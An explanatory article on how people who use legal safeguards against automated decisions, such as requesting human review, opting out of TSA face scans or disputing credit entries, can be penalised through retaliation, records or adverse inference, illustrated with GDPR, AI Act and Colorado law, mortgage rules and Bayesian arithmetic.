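# When Using a Safeguard Against Automated Decisions Counts Against You

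## What safeguards exist against automated decisions, and how can using one count against you?

An automated decision is one that relies heavily or entirely on software to judge a person. The software turns data about the person into a score or category, which leads to an outcome such as a refused loan, a closed account or a stopped benefit. Laws in Europe, some American states and elsewhere give people rights against such decisions. Depending on the place, a person may refuse in advance to let the system judge or identify them, see the data it used, correct that data, contest the result, or ask for a human to review the case. The word *safeguard* covers all of these rights.

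The organisation that made the decision usually learns who has used a safeguard. A benefits officer may suspect that a claimant who asks about a decision is dishonest, and a manager may consider an employee who demands a review difficult. Lawyers call it an adverse inference when someone draws a conclusion against a person because that person used or refused something. A legal right may be of little use to people who expect such an inference.

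### One decision from start to finish

Imagine a woman who receives housing benefit. Each month the agency uses a model to score how likely each claim is to be fraudulent, based on data that include declared income, past addresses and the number of adults registered at the home. If a score passes the agency's threshold, the system flags the claim and suspends the payment. In March it flags hers because her brother registered at her flat after a separation, though he never lived there. A second adult often means a second income that the claimant should have declared, and nothing in the data distinguishes her from someone who is hiding a working partner.

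She learns from a letter that her payment has stopped, and what she can do next depends heavily on what the letter says. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 submissions to the Australian government about proposed AI ethics principles to identify the steps a challenge needs. The person must learn that a decision was made and that there is a way to contest it. She needs enough explanation to judge whether a challenge is worth making, and a channel for requesting a review. Somebody must then carry out the review and tell her the new outcome. None of the submissions described what the channel should look like, although this matters in practice. The paper cites a survey of 519 social media users, of whom 230 had appealed against a moderation decision. Many of the 230 had difficulty appealing, and often the platform had not told them how to start.

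The safeguards apply at different points on this path. Before the decision, a person can opt out, refusing to let an automated system judge or identify them at all. Access and correction apply to the data. After the decision, a person can contest the outcome or ask for a human to review it. Correction would help the claimant if the register listed a stranger at her address by mistake, but the register is accurate. Her brother did register there, and the model drew the wrong conclusion from it. She needs to explain this to a person, so she asks for a review. The reviewer who opens her file sees both the flag and her request.

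### Article 22 of the GDPR, and the Uber fine

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's data protection law and has applied since 2018. Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises them. For contracts and consent, Article 22(3) requires the organisation to offer at least human intervention, a chance for the person to give their point of view, and a way to contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, as is more likely for a benefits agency, that law must provide suitable safeguards. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such a decision and its consequences, as *Data Governance for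 Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out. Article 16 lets them have inaccurate data corrected.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many scholars doubt these rules protect people effectively, partly because many kinds of automated decision fall outside them. If a caseworker presses a button to confirm each suspension, for example, the agency can argue that Article 22 does not apply.

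The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had an easier case when it fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. Complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022 had led to the investigation. The European Data Protection Board's official summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, describes how accounts were automatically deactivated, temporarily on suspicion of fraud or after low customer ratings, and permanently if the ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were deactivated. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automation.

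These decisions fell under Article 22 because of the "complete absence of human intervention" in making them, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator, which worked with the Dutch authority on the case. In Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), Monique Verdier, deputy chair of the Dutch authority, says that a human should have reviewed the decisions first. On that view, a review that a driver can get only after the income has stopped comes too late to make the deactivation a human decision.

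Uber disputes both the facts and the amount. In a Reuters report carried by Euronext, the company said that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions were usually brief, and that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. It has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

Even if the fine stands, it does not change the situation of the caseworker with the button. Draft guidance that the Dutch authority put out for consultation in March 2025 is more relevant to her. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the draft would require human assessors to have real authority to overrule the algorithm and to use that authority when the case warrants it. The law behind these safeguards may also change, since the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to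 recast Article 22 from an individual right into a set of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions.

In the Uber case, the authority applied Article 22(1) as a prohibition that Uber had to respect whether or not any driver objected, even though the article reads like a right that somebody has to claim. When every driver gets a human check before deactivation, nobody has to single themselves out by requesting one.

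### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a separate law, adds a right to an explanation in Article 86. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) lists the conditions. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in the act's Annex III (except point 2, on critical infrastructure). It must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider those effects adverse to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then give them a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but Article 86 does not oblige anyone to reconsider the decision. The right applies even if the decision was not solely automated, so an organisation cannot avoid it by having a caseworker approve the system's output.

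The act applies in general from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main rules for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. The amended *Article 113*, which sets the dates, does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so on a literal reading the right in Article 86 has existed since August 2026. But that right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore ties the right's practical reach to 2 December 2027, which seems the safer reading.

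The claimant may have to wait longer because of a transitional rule. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), from the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that a type of system lawfully on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the new obligations as long as its design does not change significantly. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030, according to the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum.

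### Colorado's definition of meaningful human review

Colorado's law is more specific about what a review must be. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and it replaces an AI statute passed two years earlier. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 in fields that include employment, housing, lending, insurance and public benefits. It covers any system whose output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, a much lower threshold than requiring the decision to be "solely" automated.

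When such a decision goes against someone, the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, has thirty days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language and to explain the person's rights. The person can then ask how to correct inaccurate personal data, though opinions, predictions and scores are exempt from correction. The person can also ask for meaningful human review, which the deployer must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The definition has these elements:

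- The reviewer is an individual whom the deployer designates and who has authority to approve, modify or override the decision. A clerk who can only pass complaints upstairs does not qualify.
- The reviewer considers the relevant primary evidence that is available. For the claimant that would mean the tenancy papers and her brother's proof of living elsewhere, and not merely a summary of why the score was high.
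- The reviewer has training in conducting the review.
- The reviewer does not default to the system's output.
- The reviewer has enough information to understand what the output is for, its material limitations, the categories of data that went into it and the principal factors behind it. The deployer need not open up source code, model weights or other trade secrets for this.

These requirements are demanding, but a reviewer could meet all of them and still hold the request against the claimant. She could have the training and the authority, read the tenancy papers, and give the score no special deference, all while thinking that people with nothing to hide do not usually make this much fuss. The definition does not rule this out, and the act has no clause against retaliation.

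It is doubtful that the act would help this claimant. It covers public benefits but excludes "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention". The exclusion also mentions monitoring and reporting controls that state or federal law requires, and it is unclear whether that requirement narrows the whole phrase or only its last few words. An agency would say that a fraud flag falls outside the act. The claimant would answer that stopping her benefit is an eligibility decision, whatever tool prompted it. She could not sue under the act to settle the question, because only the attorney general can enforce it.

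### What a right to contest is for

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that American law should give individuals a right to contest AI decisions, in addition to the system-wide regulation that most US proposals favour. They model it on due process, the legal tradition that entitles a person to notice and a hearing when the state takes something away. They sort the possible designs along two axes, from fixed rules to open standards and from procedural to substantive rights. The second axis matters to claimants because a purely procedural right guarantees them a reviewer without specifying what the reviewer may count against them.

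Lyons and colleagues found less agreement in their Australian submissions. Some treated contestability as an end in itself, and a couple of these called it a fundamental democratic right. Others saw it as a means to fairness, accountability or autonomy. The submissions shared the idea that it protects individuals facing a more powerful decision maker. Most came from academics and companies, so the people most likely to be subject to such decisions had little say. Contestability can also benefit the public. One submission warned that without challenges a failing system can go unnoticed for a long time. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* makes the same point about government systems, where one person's challenge can expose an error that affects many.

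Penalizing people for using a safeguard undermines both of its purposes. It leaves the individual less protected and keeps the error hidden, so the next claimant whose brother uses her address gets the same letter.

### Three routes to harm

The claimant's request can hurt her in three ways. The reviewer may infer something unfavorable about her from it. The agency may record it, and a later model may use the record. Someone may also retaliate against her or place extra burdens on her.

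Retaliation is the most familiar way that using a safeguard can count against someone. It means deliberately disadvantaging a person for using a right, as when a caseworker, irritated by the extra work, opens an inspection of the person's other benefits. Using a safeguard can also create burdens without any ill will. For example, an agency might keep a benefit payment suspended during the review, ask for two years of bank statements, and move the case to a slower manual queue. Six weeks of that may harm someone living on the benefit more than the automated flag did.

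The record of her request is a less visible risk. The agency dates the request and enters it in the file. In Colorado a deployer must keep, for at least three years, the records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance, and it is hard to see how it could show that it had offered reviews without some record of who asked for them. So a rule that lets the attorney general check on deployers also produces data on who requested review. If the agency later trains a new fraud model on its old files, the model may give weight to those requests without any official intending it or noticing. The agency will also have examined reviewed claims more closely than the rest, and so will have found more wrong with them, whether or not they contained more problems. Deleting the entry may not be enough, because a code for manual handling might remain and serve as a proxy, that is, a piece of data that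 lets a model recover a fact someone removed from its inputs.

The reviewer's inference is the hardest of the three to deal with. Economists call an action a signal when others use it to infer something they cannot observe about the person who takes it. The reviewer cannot observe whether the claimant is hiding a partner, but she can observe the request for a review. What she can infer from it depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which guilty claimants ask for a review divided by the rate at which innocent claimants do. A request is evidence of guilt if the ratio is above 1 and evidence of innocence if it is below 1. The ratio could plausibly be either, since innocent people are indignant and have papers to show, while guilty people may think they have nothing to lose by trying.

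Suppose that the ratio is above 1 at this agency. A reviewer who counts the request against the claimant is then reasoning correctly about claimants in general but reaching a worse answer about this one. A rule against retaliation would not cover this, because it prohibits acting from a bad motive and she is trying to get the case right. If asked to justify the outcome, she will sincerely point to the second adult on the register, and she may not know that the request changed her decision. Unlike forbidding spite, forbidding the inference also makes decisions less accurate, because a reviewer who disregards a true signal will sometimes approve a fraudulent claim.

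Human review can even cause a request for review to count against the person who made it. In the Australian consultation, as Lyons and colleagues report, National Australia Bank objected that contesting a decision exposes it to "undue bias" when a human remakes it. The bank was defending automation, but its objection had merit. The claimant's request could not have affected the model's decision to flag her in March, because she had not yet made it.

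## Where has using a safeguard already counted against people?

The benefits claimant is invented, but real people have had similar trouble. At American airports, some security officers have mocked, delayed or refused passengers who declined a face scan. American mortgage underwriting rules make lenders handle some applications differently because the borrower has disputed an entry in her credit report.

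Declining a face scan is fully an opt-out, while a credit dispute is a less exact example of a safeguard. The borrower is correcting data held by a credit reporting company, possibly before she has applied for any loan, and she may not be thinking about automated decisions at all. But the dispute is noted in her report, and that note later affects how underwriting software and the lender treat her. The harm at the airport comes mostly through retaliation and extra burdens, whereas the borrower faces extra burdens because of the record of her dispute. Neither case isolates the effect of a reviewer's private inference, which rarely leaves evidence.

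### Declining a face scan at an American airport

At many American airport checkpoints, a Transportation Security Administration (TSA) officer asks passengers to stand in front of a camera. Software turns the photograph into a faceprint, a mathematical description of the face, and compares it with the photo on the passenger's licence or passport. By May 2025 the TSA had more than 2,100 of these devices at over 250 airports and planned to expand to more than 430 airports. A passenger can decline the photo, and the officer should then check the document without the software.

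The TSA says that declining carries no penalty. In its factsheet, as of June 2025, the agency promised that the manual check "will not take longer" and that nobody will lose their place in line. It also said that passengers may decline "without recourse", presumably meaning without repercussions. An officer who punishes a refusal is therefore breaking TSA policy.

*Comply to Fly?* (Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, 2025), a report for the Algorithmic Justice League, compares this policy with passengers' accounts. The League is a campaign group that wants the TSA to stop using facial recognition. It put a survey on its website and promoted it through social media, email and newsletters, in a campaign that also told people they could opt out and invited them to describe what happened. The survey received 864 responses between 2023 and June 2025. The main analysis uses the 420 about TSA checkpoints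 on trips from 1 March 2024 onwards, when the agency considered the programme fully operational. These responses cover 91 airports, and 49 of the responses concern Boston Logan, in the League's home city.

The respondents volunteered to take part. Of the 411 who gave a clear answer about whether they had asked to opt out, 237 had, which is almost certainly a much higher share than among ordinary passengers. People who follow a campaign against face scans are more likely to refuse one, and people who had a bad time at the checkpoint have more reason to fill in a form about it. The percentages in the report therefore describe only the respondents and cannot be used to estimate how often officers mistreat passengers in general.

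#### What passengers were told

The most quoted finding is that officers did not tell 99 percent of respondents about the opt-out. Only four people reported that an officer had sought their consent. Buolamwini and colleagues treat asking for consent and mentioning the right to refuse as the same thing. They are not quite the same, but either way officers very rarely raised the subject. Selection bias probably affects this finding less than it affects the reports of rudeness, because an officer decides whether to mention the opt-out before learning who objects to the scan.

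The TSA relies on signs instead. In a 2020 privacy assessment, it acknowledged that passengers might not know about the photograph, but said that the camera was obvious and that signs would explain the alternative. Of the 420 respondents, 233 saw no sign about opting out, and 90 of the 187 who did see one still said they had received no clear information about the programme. The signs seem to have improved, since people who travelled before March 2024 were less likely to report seeing one.

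The Regulatory Review's *TSA Facial Recognition Raises Traveler Rights Concerns* summarises an argument by a scholar named Redmon that travellers' ability to decline facial recognition often exists only in theory. He notes that signs tend to use phrases such as "biometric identity technology" instead of the plainer "facial recognition". His argument draws partly on the League's accounts, so it does not independently confirm them.

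When officers don't mention the opt-out, passengers who use it stand out more. If every officer asked "photo or manual check?", choosing the manual check would be unremarkable. Instead, a passenger with a queue behind her has to interrupt a routine that everyone ahead of her has followed, and make her request to the officer who is about to decide whether she gets through.

#### What happened to those who declined

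Of the 237 people who asked to opt out, 195 said they had succeeded, 29 said they had not, and 13 were unsure. The rest of the evidence comes from people's written comments, which the League's staff tagged by hand. Across all 420 responses, 56 people described an officer pressuring or discouraging them after they asked, 36 said the officer had ignored or refused the request, and 29 said an officer had told them it was too late.

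Of the 192 people who described how officers treated them, 130 reported negative treatment and 64 reported respectful treatment (two reported both). At Seattle-Tacoma, an officer told a passenger who declined that the refusal was ridiculous and that he "must be stupid". At Fort Lauderdale, an officer raised his voice and said that he had already taken the picture and that there were a thousand cameras in the airport anyway.

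Two accounts from March 2025 come from the same Las Vegas airport, which the League lists under both its current name, Harry Reid International, and its old one, McCarran. One passenger said that she thought the photo was optional, and the officer replied that this was fine and that she just had to tell him. The other watched an officer close the lane, carry her documents to another one and leave her standing for five minutes. The officer then spent five more minutes on the documents and suggested that she allow the photo next time. Both passengers had the same right under the same policy, so if both accounts are accurate, how much trouble they had using it depended heavily on which officer they met.

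Some of the delay may have involved no ill will. A passenger at San Francisco said an officer sighed, berated her and sent her to a colleague because he lacked the right tool for a manual check. The colleague lacked it too and sent her back, and she waited about ten minutes while someone fetched it. The officer was hostile, but she would have waited about as long with a polite one, because the checkpoint wasn't equipped for the alternative that the TSA promises.

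The report also counts 27 people whom officers set aside for "extra manual screening" after they opted out, one of whom missed a flight partly because of the delay. The example that follows this figure is the slow document check in Las Vegas, not a search. People who decline the scan are supposed to get a manual document check, so the 27 may include people who received the promised alternative and found it slow. The report has better evidence of a penalty from Boston, where three passengers believed that officers had put them through secondary security screening because they had opted out. That evidence still rests on what the passengers believed about the officers' reasons, and officers also pick people for secondary screening on other grounds.

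#### Suspicion, annoyance or procedure

An officer who spends five minutes checking a passenger's licence might suspect her, might want to teach her a lesson, or might just be doing by eye what the camera would otherwise have done. The accounts don't show which. Some extra care would be reasonable, because a person travelling on someone else's licence has a good reason to avoid a machine that compares faces with licences.

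The respondents gave reasons that have nothing to do with hiding an identity. Nearly half, 202 of the 420, raised concerns about privacy or the handling of their data. One man had applied for a top secret clearance, and the 2015 breach of federal personnel records exposed ten years of his background information. He did not want the government to hold his biometrics as well. Others worried about errors, and 39 mentioned biased or discriminatory systems. However, people who answer a privacy campaign's survey are bound to give privacy reasons, and an impostor would be unlikely to fill it in.

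It is also unclear whether anybody records a refusal. The accounts do not show that it enters a passenger's file or affects a later trip. Some officers reportedly told people that opting out would get them "put on a list". Buolamwini and colleagues class this as false, along with claims that the scan was mandatory and that the police would be called. In all, 23 respondents reported false statements of some kind. The harm documented so far therefore happens at the checkpoint. A real list would be more serious, because passengers could not avoid it by going to a friendlier officer.

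A threat can discourage people even if no one carries it out. Of the 174 respondents who did not ask to opt out, 35 said they had felt uncomfortable asking or had feared the consequences. Another 83 had not known they could ask, 48 said the scan had happened before they had a chance, and the other eight just answered "no".

#### The oversight board's report

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, published a staff report on the same programme in May 2025. According to Buolamwini and colleagues, the staff found 97 complaints mentioning facial recognition that travellers filed with the TSA between May 2023 and February 2024. The TSA receives about 2,000 reports of all kinds every day, so 97 in ten months looks like very few.

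The League replies that passengers had no proper way to complain. The TSA's complaint system had no category for facial recognition, and the board's staff recommended that the agency set up procedures to collect such complaints, investigate them and track patterns over time. This is a fair objection to treating 97 as the number of people with a grievance, since the agency's figure misses those who never complained. But the League's survey is no better a measure of frequency, because it attracted people who wanted to complain. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many passengers declined a scan without incident, and neither source counts them.

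A more direct test of the TSA's promise would time passengers who accept the photo and passengers who decline it, at the same checkpoints and hours, and record who gets a further search. The survey includes no such comparison. Its accounts are uncorroborated, but they indicate that refusals have sometimes led to insults and delays at a number of airports, contrary to official policy.

The board's staff and the League also disagree on the remedy. The staff recommended keeping the programme voluntary and proposed improvements, while the League wants it halted and would accept a later version only if passengers opted in. Some members of Congress have proposed replacing the agency's promise with a legal rule. Papers, Please! (2025), a blog critical of the TSA, describes a bill reintroduced that year which would authorise the scans provided the agency gives notice and does not subject people who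 opt out to "discriminatory treatment" or additional screening. The blog objects that Congress should not have to forbid the TSA from doing what it never had the power to do.

### Disputing an entry in a credit report

The evidence on mortgages has almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses to the evidence on airports. The official rules state exactly what happens to a borrower who has used the safeguard, so there is no need to rely on volunteers' recollections, but they do not show how many borrowers are worse off as a result.

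A credit report lists a person's accounts with creditors, which mortgage professionals call tradelines, and shows whether she has paid on time. If she thinks an entry is wrong, she can dispute it, and the account then appears in the report as disputed. A lender who orders the report for a mortgage application sees that label, and the lender's software reads it too.

#### Two assessments at Fannie Mae

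Fannie Mae, a government-backed company, buys mortgages from lenders on conditions it sets. Lenders run applications through its software, Desktop Underwriter (DU), which either recommends approval or does not. Fannie Mae's *B3-5.3-09, DU Credit Report Analysis* (2025) explains how the software handles disputed accounts.

It first assesses the application with every account included, disputed or not. If the result is an approval, the lender need do nothing further about the dispute. If the result is anything else, the software runs a second assessment without the disputed accounts. When that produces an approval, the lender has to investigate. There are then several possibilities:

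- The account is not the borrower's. The lender documents this, and the approval stands.
- The account is hers, but she can disprove the bad information, for instance with cancelled cheques. The approval stands here too.
- The account is hers and the information is accurate and complete. The loan cannot go through on the automated approval, although the lender may be able to assess it by hand.

In one of the guide's examples, a son's account appears in the report of his father, who has the same name. The father disputes the account and can confirm that he owes nothing on it. In another example, the report shows a mortgage payment sixty days late in January of the previous year. The borrower disputes this but has no document showing he paid on time, so the loan does not qualify.

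This second borrower may be telling the truth, since people lose bank statements and a missing cancelled cheque does not prove that a payment was late. But his dispute did not make things worse for him. Without it, the software would have run only the first assessment and failed to approve him. The dispute got him a second assessment and a chance to produce evidence. At the automated stage, then, Fannie Mae follows something close to a no-worse-off rule, under which a challenge can improve the outcome but cannot worsen it.

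The borrower is less protected when a person underwrites the loan from the start. Under Fannie Mae's *B3-5.2-03, Accuracy of Credit Information in a Credit Report* (2017), a lender who finds several disputed accounts, or a dispute about a mortgage, should get a written explanation from the borrower. The lender then decides whether the explanation is reasonable and whether to ask for more documents. The reviewer is therefore judging the borrower partly by how she used her right to dispute credit information, and the guide does not forbid reviewers from thinking less of someone who disputes a lot.

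Even winning a dispute can leave a borrower without a usable credit score. If the credit reporting company confirms that the entry is wrong but cannot correct the file before the lender has to decide, a lender underwriting manually is not allowed to use her score and must rely on her payment history instead. This is sensible, because the score is based on a known error, but whether it helps her depends on how the underwriter sees the rest of her history.

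#### Manual review at the Federal Housing Administration

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), part of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), insures mortgages that private lenders make. Its scoring tool, the TOTAL Mortgage Scorecard, rates each application "Accept" or "Refer". "Refer" means a human underwriter must assess it.

When the scorecard accepts a borrower who has disputed accounts, HUD's *Collections and Disputed Accounts* (2013) requires the lender to add up the balances of the disputed accounts that are "derogatory". These are debts in collection, debts the creditor has written off, and accounts with late payments in the previous 24 months. If the total is $1,000 or more, the lender must downgrade the application to manual underwriting, even though the scorecard accepted it.

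The $1,000 excludes medical debts. It also excludes debts that result from identity theft or unauthorised use, if the lender has papers such as a police report or a letter from the creditor. Disputes over accounts in good standing do not trigger the downgrade, according to ACES's *II.A.4.b. Credit Requirements (TOTAL)* (2015), which reproduces later wording from HUD's handbook. The lender must still consider how those accounts affect the borrower's ability to repay.

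The mortgage broker Gustan Cho Associates reports in *FHA Mortgage Guidelines on Credit Disputes* that the $1,000 rule still applies under the version of the handbook published in August 2026.

In a 2013 companion letter, HUD justifies the rule by explaining that the credit score behind the scorecard leaves out accounts that the credit report marks as disputed. A borrower with a bad debt might therefore receive an Accept only because the software never counted the debt. Sending the file to a person brings the debt back into consideration. By HUD's reasoning, the lender infers nothing from the fact that the borrower disputed the debt and is restoring information that the dispute removed from the score.

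It is a good reason, but the rule catches some people whom it does not fit. Take a borrower who disputes a $1,200 debt in collection that is neither medical nor the result of identity theft. What the dispute does to her depends on how strong the rest of her application is:

| Strength of the application | Desktop Underwriter, no dispute | Desktop Underwriter, with dispute | FHA scorecard, no dispute | FHA scorecard, with dispute |
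|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good enough even with the debt counted | Approval | Approval | Accept | Manual underwriting |
| Good enough only with the debt left out | No approval | Approval if the investigation supports her | Manual underwriting | Manual underwriting |
| Not good enough either way | No approval | No approval | Manual underwriting | Manual underwriting |

Under the FHA's rule, the dispute changes how the application is reviewed only for the strongest applicant. The scorecard would have accepted her even with the debt counted, but she loses the automated acceptance because she disputed it. The weaker applicants would have gone to a human underwriter anyway, so the rule does them little harm, and the middle one may even benefit from having her objection on file.

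Desktop Underwriter avoids this by counting the disputed debt first and leaving it out only if the application fails with it included. The FHA may have found this approach harder because its scorecard depends on a credit score that already omits disputed accounts. That would explain the rule, but a strong applicant is still worse off for disputing an entry that would not have prevented her approval.

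Because she disputed a debt, she must go through a human review. Unlike the benefits claimant, she did not ask for one and did not need it, because the software had already accepted her. The broker Gustan Cho Associates says the reviewer may want a letter about the dispute, proof of its basis, and evidence about income, savings, employment and housing payments. The lender must also count a monthly payment on the disputed debt as though she had never challenged it. Manual underwriting is not a refusal, and the broker stresses that many borrowers get through it. But the extra paperwork can matter to someone who has already signed a purchase contract, and the broker advises people to deal with disputes before signing one.

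#### Why lenders distrust disputes

Lenders also have reason to be cautious because some borrowers dispute accurate entries to raise their scores. National Mortgage Professional's *HUD Now Requires Many Credit Report Disputes Resolved* traces the policies to this problem, since disputing a bad account tends to improve the score while the dispute is open.

A borrower can gain a lot by disputing a debt she really owes. According to Gustan Cho Associates, an FHA borrower with a credit score of at least 580 can borrow up to 96.5 percent of a home's price, while one who scores between 500 and 579 can borrow only 90 percent. On a $300,000 house, the minimum down payment is $10,500 in the first case and $30,000 in the second. If the dispute raised her score from 575 to 580, she could put down $19,500 less. A lender who ignored every dispute mark would therefore give borrowers like her a reason to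 dispute genuine debts.

HUD's first policy, in 2012, was much harsher than the present rule. According to National Mortgage Professional, buyers with disputes of more than $1,000 that were less than two years old had to resolve them to get a mortgage. They had to pay the remaining balance, or agree to a payment plan and make at least three payments, even though they said they did not owe the debt. Paying it down to just under $1,000 was not enough. Disputes arising from identity theft were exempt.

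HUD rescinded the policy after what Inside Mortgage Finance's *Disputed Debt Policy Lifted, New Guidance Coming* calls "widespread objection by stakeholders". The 2013 rule replaced mandatory payment with mandatory review by an underwriter. This is much better for an honest borrower, who can now show her evidence instead of paying. Fannie Mae appears to have moved further. At the time of the 2012 policy, the trade press described its requirements as tighter than HUD's, but under its current software a dispute causes no difficulty for a borrower who would qualify anyway.

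The rules set out, step by step, how a dispute mark can change a lender's handling of an application. They don't contain figures on how many strong applicants lose an automated acceptance each year, how long the manual route delays them, or how many end up without a loan. Without those figures, it would be wrong to claim that people commonly lose a mortgage because they disputed an entry.

#### When the lender wants the dispute gone

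Lenders may also set stricter conditions than the FHA's, which the industry calls overlays. Gustan Cho Associates warns that some lenders tell borrowers to remove every dispute from their credit reports, including disputes the FHA would allow. The firm has a commercial interest in this warning, since it advertises that it has no overlays of its own, and it gives no figures for how common the practice is. But lenders do have an incentive to ask, because an open dispute means more work for them, which they avoid if the borrower withdraws it.

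If she withdraws the dispute, she gives up trying to correct her record, and the entry may count toward her score again. Her score could then drop below 580, and the lender that asked her to clean up her file would have to require a larger down payment.

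## When is a request for review evidence about the person who makes it?

Whether the housing benefit claimant's request should change the reviewer's opinion of her depends on how often innocent and fraudulent claimants make such requests. Knowing both rates would let the reviewer calculate how strong the evidence is.

### Bayes' rule and 1,000 flagged claimants

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 4 on fraud mean one fraudulent claimant for every four innocent ones, which is a probability of 20 percent. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

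odds of fraud after the request = odds of fraud before the request × likelihood ratio

Suppose an agency's model has flagged 1,000 claimants, of whom 800 are innocent and 200 are fraudulent, so the odds of fraud start at 1 to 4. Suppose also that 40 percent of the innocent claimants ask for review and 20 percent of the fraudulent ones do. Asking is then evidence of innocence, because fraudulent claimants are half as likely to ask. This likelihood ratio of 0.5 lowers the odds of fraud for someone who asks to 1 to 8. Of the 360 claimants who ask, 320 are innocent and 40 are fraudulent, so 11 percent of those who ask are fraudulent, compared with 25 percent of those who don't.

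Suppose claimants hear that officials hold requests for review against people, and the share of innocent claimants who ask drops to 10 percent while fraudulent claimants ask at the same rate as before. There are then 80 innocent askers and 40 fraudulent ones. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds that an asker is fraudulent rise to 1 to 2, or a probability of 33 percent. Asking has become evidence of fraud, although the number of fraudulent claimants among the 1,000 has not changed.

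| | Innocent who ask | Fraudulent who ask | Likelihood ratio | Fraudulent share of askers | Fraudulent share of non-askers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little fear | 320 of 800 | 40 of 200 | 0.5 | 11% | 25% |
| Fear among the innocent | 80 of 800 | 40 of 200 | 2 | 33% | 18% |
| Everyone asks | 800 of 800 | 200 of 200 | 1 | 20% | nobody left |

The shares of fraudulent claimants among askers and non-askers, weighted by group size, always average 20 percent. So a reviewer who thinks better of people who ask should, to be consistent, think a little less of those who don't. When there is little fear, a claimant who misses the deadline because she did not understand the letter belongs to a group in which one person in four is fraudulent.

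Even when fear deters some innocent claimants from requesting a review, two in three of those who request one have done nothing wrong, and the papers in the file should usually matter much more than the request. Suppose innocent claimants are ten times as likely as fraudulent ones to be able to produce a lease showing that the brother lives elsewhere. The lease then lowers the odds that the claimant committed fraud from 1:2 to 1:20, a probability of about 5 percent. If the reviewer had ignored the request and started from odds of 1:4, she would have ended at about 2 percent.

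Multiplying the two ratios like this is correct only if, within each group, people with a lease are no more likely to ask for review than people without one. That is doubtful. Innocent claimants may ask more often because they have papers to show. A reviewer who has read the papers and also gives credit for the request would then be counting the same fact twice.

### How suspicion can create its own evidence

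Two agencies with identical claimants and identical software could hold opposite views of people who request review, and both could be right. If reviewers at the first agency treat requests as routine, innocent people ask freely, and the reviewers are right to think well of those who ask. If reviewers at the second distrust requests, innocent people hear about this and stay away, which makes the distrust accurate even if the reviewers had no evidence for it when they started. A statistician hired by the second agency to check would find fraud among 33 percent of those who ask and 18 percent of the rest, and might well report that the distrust was justified. She could not tell from those figures that honest claimants would come forward if the distrust ended.

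This explanation requires fear to reduce requests from the innocent by a larger proportion than requests from the fraudulent. If fear halved both rates, to 20 percent for the innocent and 10 percent for the fraudulent, the likelihood ratio would stay at 0.5. If it deterred mainly the fraudulent, a request would become even stronger evidence of innocence. In the example, where 20 percent of the fraudulent ask for review, a request becomes evidence of guilt only if the rate among the innocent falls below 20 percent.

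It is unclear whether fear would deter innocent or fraudulent claimants more. An innocent claimant may receive other benefits and be on good terms with her caseworker, so she has something to lose by seeming difficult. A fraudulent claimant whose payment has already stopped may feel she has little to lose by requesting a review, but the review also invites somebody to look closely at what she is hiding. The arithmetic proves that suspicion of people who request reviews can become justified if it deters innocent claimants more than fraudulent ones, but only data from a real agency could establish that this happens.

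An agency's records could mislead it about this even if nobody were afraid. In the earlier case with little fear, if a review catches nine frauds in ten and the agency's ordinary checks catch three in ten among people who don't ask for one, the agency would find 36 frauds among the 360 askers (10 percent) and 48 among the 640 non-askers (7.5 percent). The askers would look worse in the records even though they are less than half as likely to be fraudulent. To measure the likelihood ratio properly, the agency would have to investigate random samples of both groups with equal care.

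### Separating and pooling

The standard account of how actions reveal hidden qualities comes from the economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers want productive workers but cannot tell who is productive before hiring, though they can see who has an education. Spence assumed that education takes less effort for productive people, and asked what would follow if it taught nothing useful.

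In a simple example, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2, and employers pay people what they expect them to produce. A year of education takes a less productive worker 1 unit of effort and a more productive worker half a unit. Employers believe that anyone with at least a year and a half of education is more productive, so they pay those people 2 and everyone else 1. A less productive worker would need 1.5 units of effort to earn the extra unit of pay, so she doesn't study, but a more productive worker needs only 0.75, so she does, and the employers' belief turns out to be correct. Economists call this outcome separating, because different kinds of people reveal which kind they are by acting differently.

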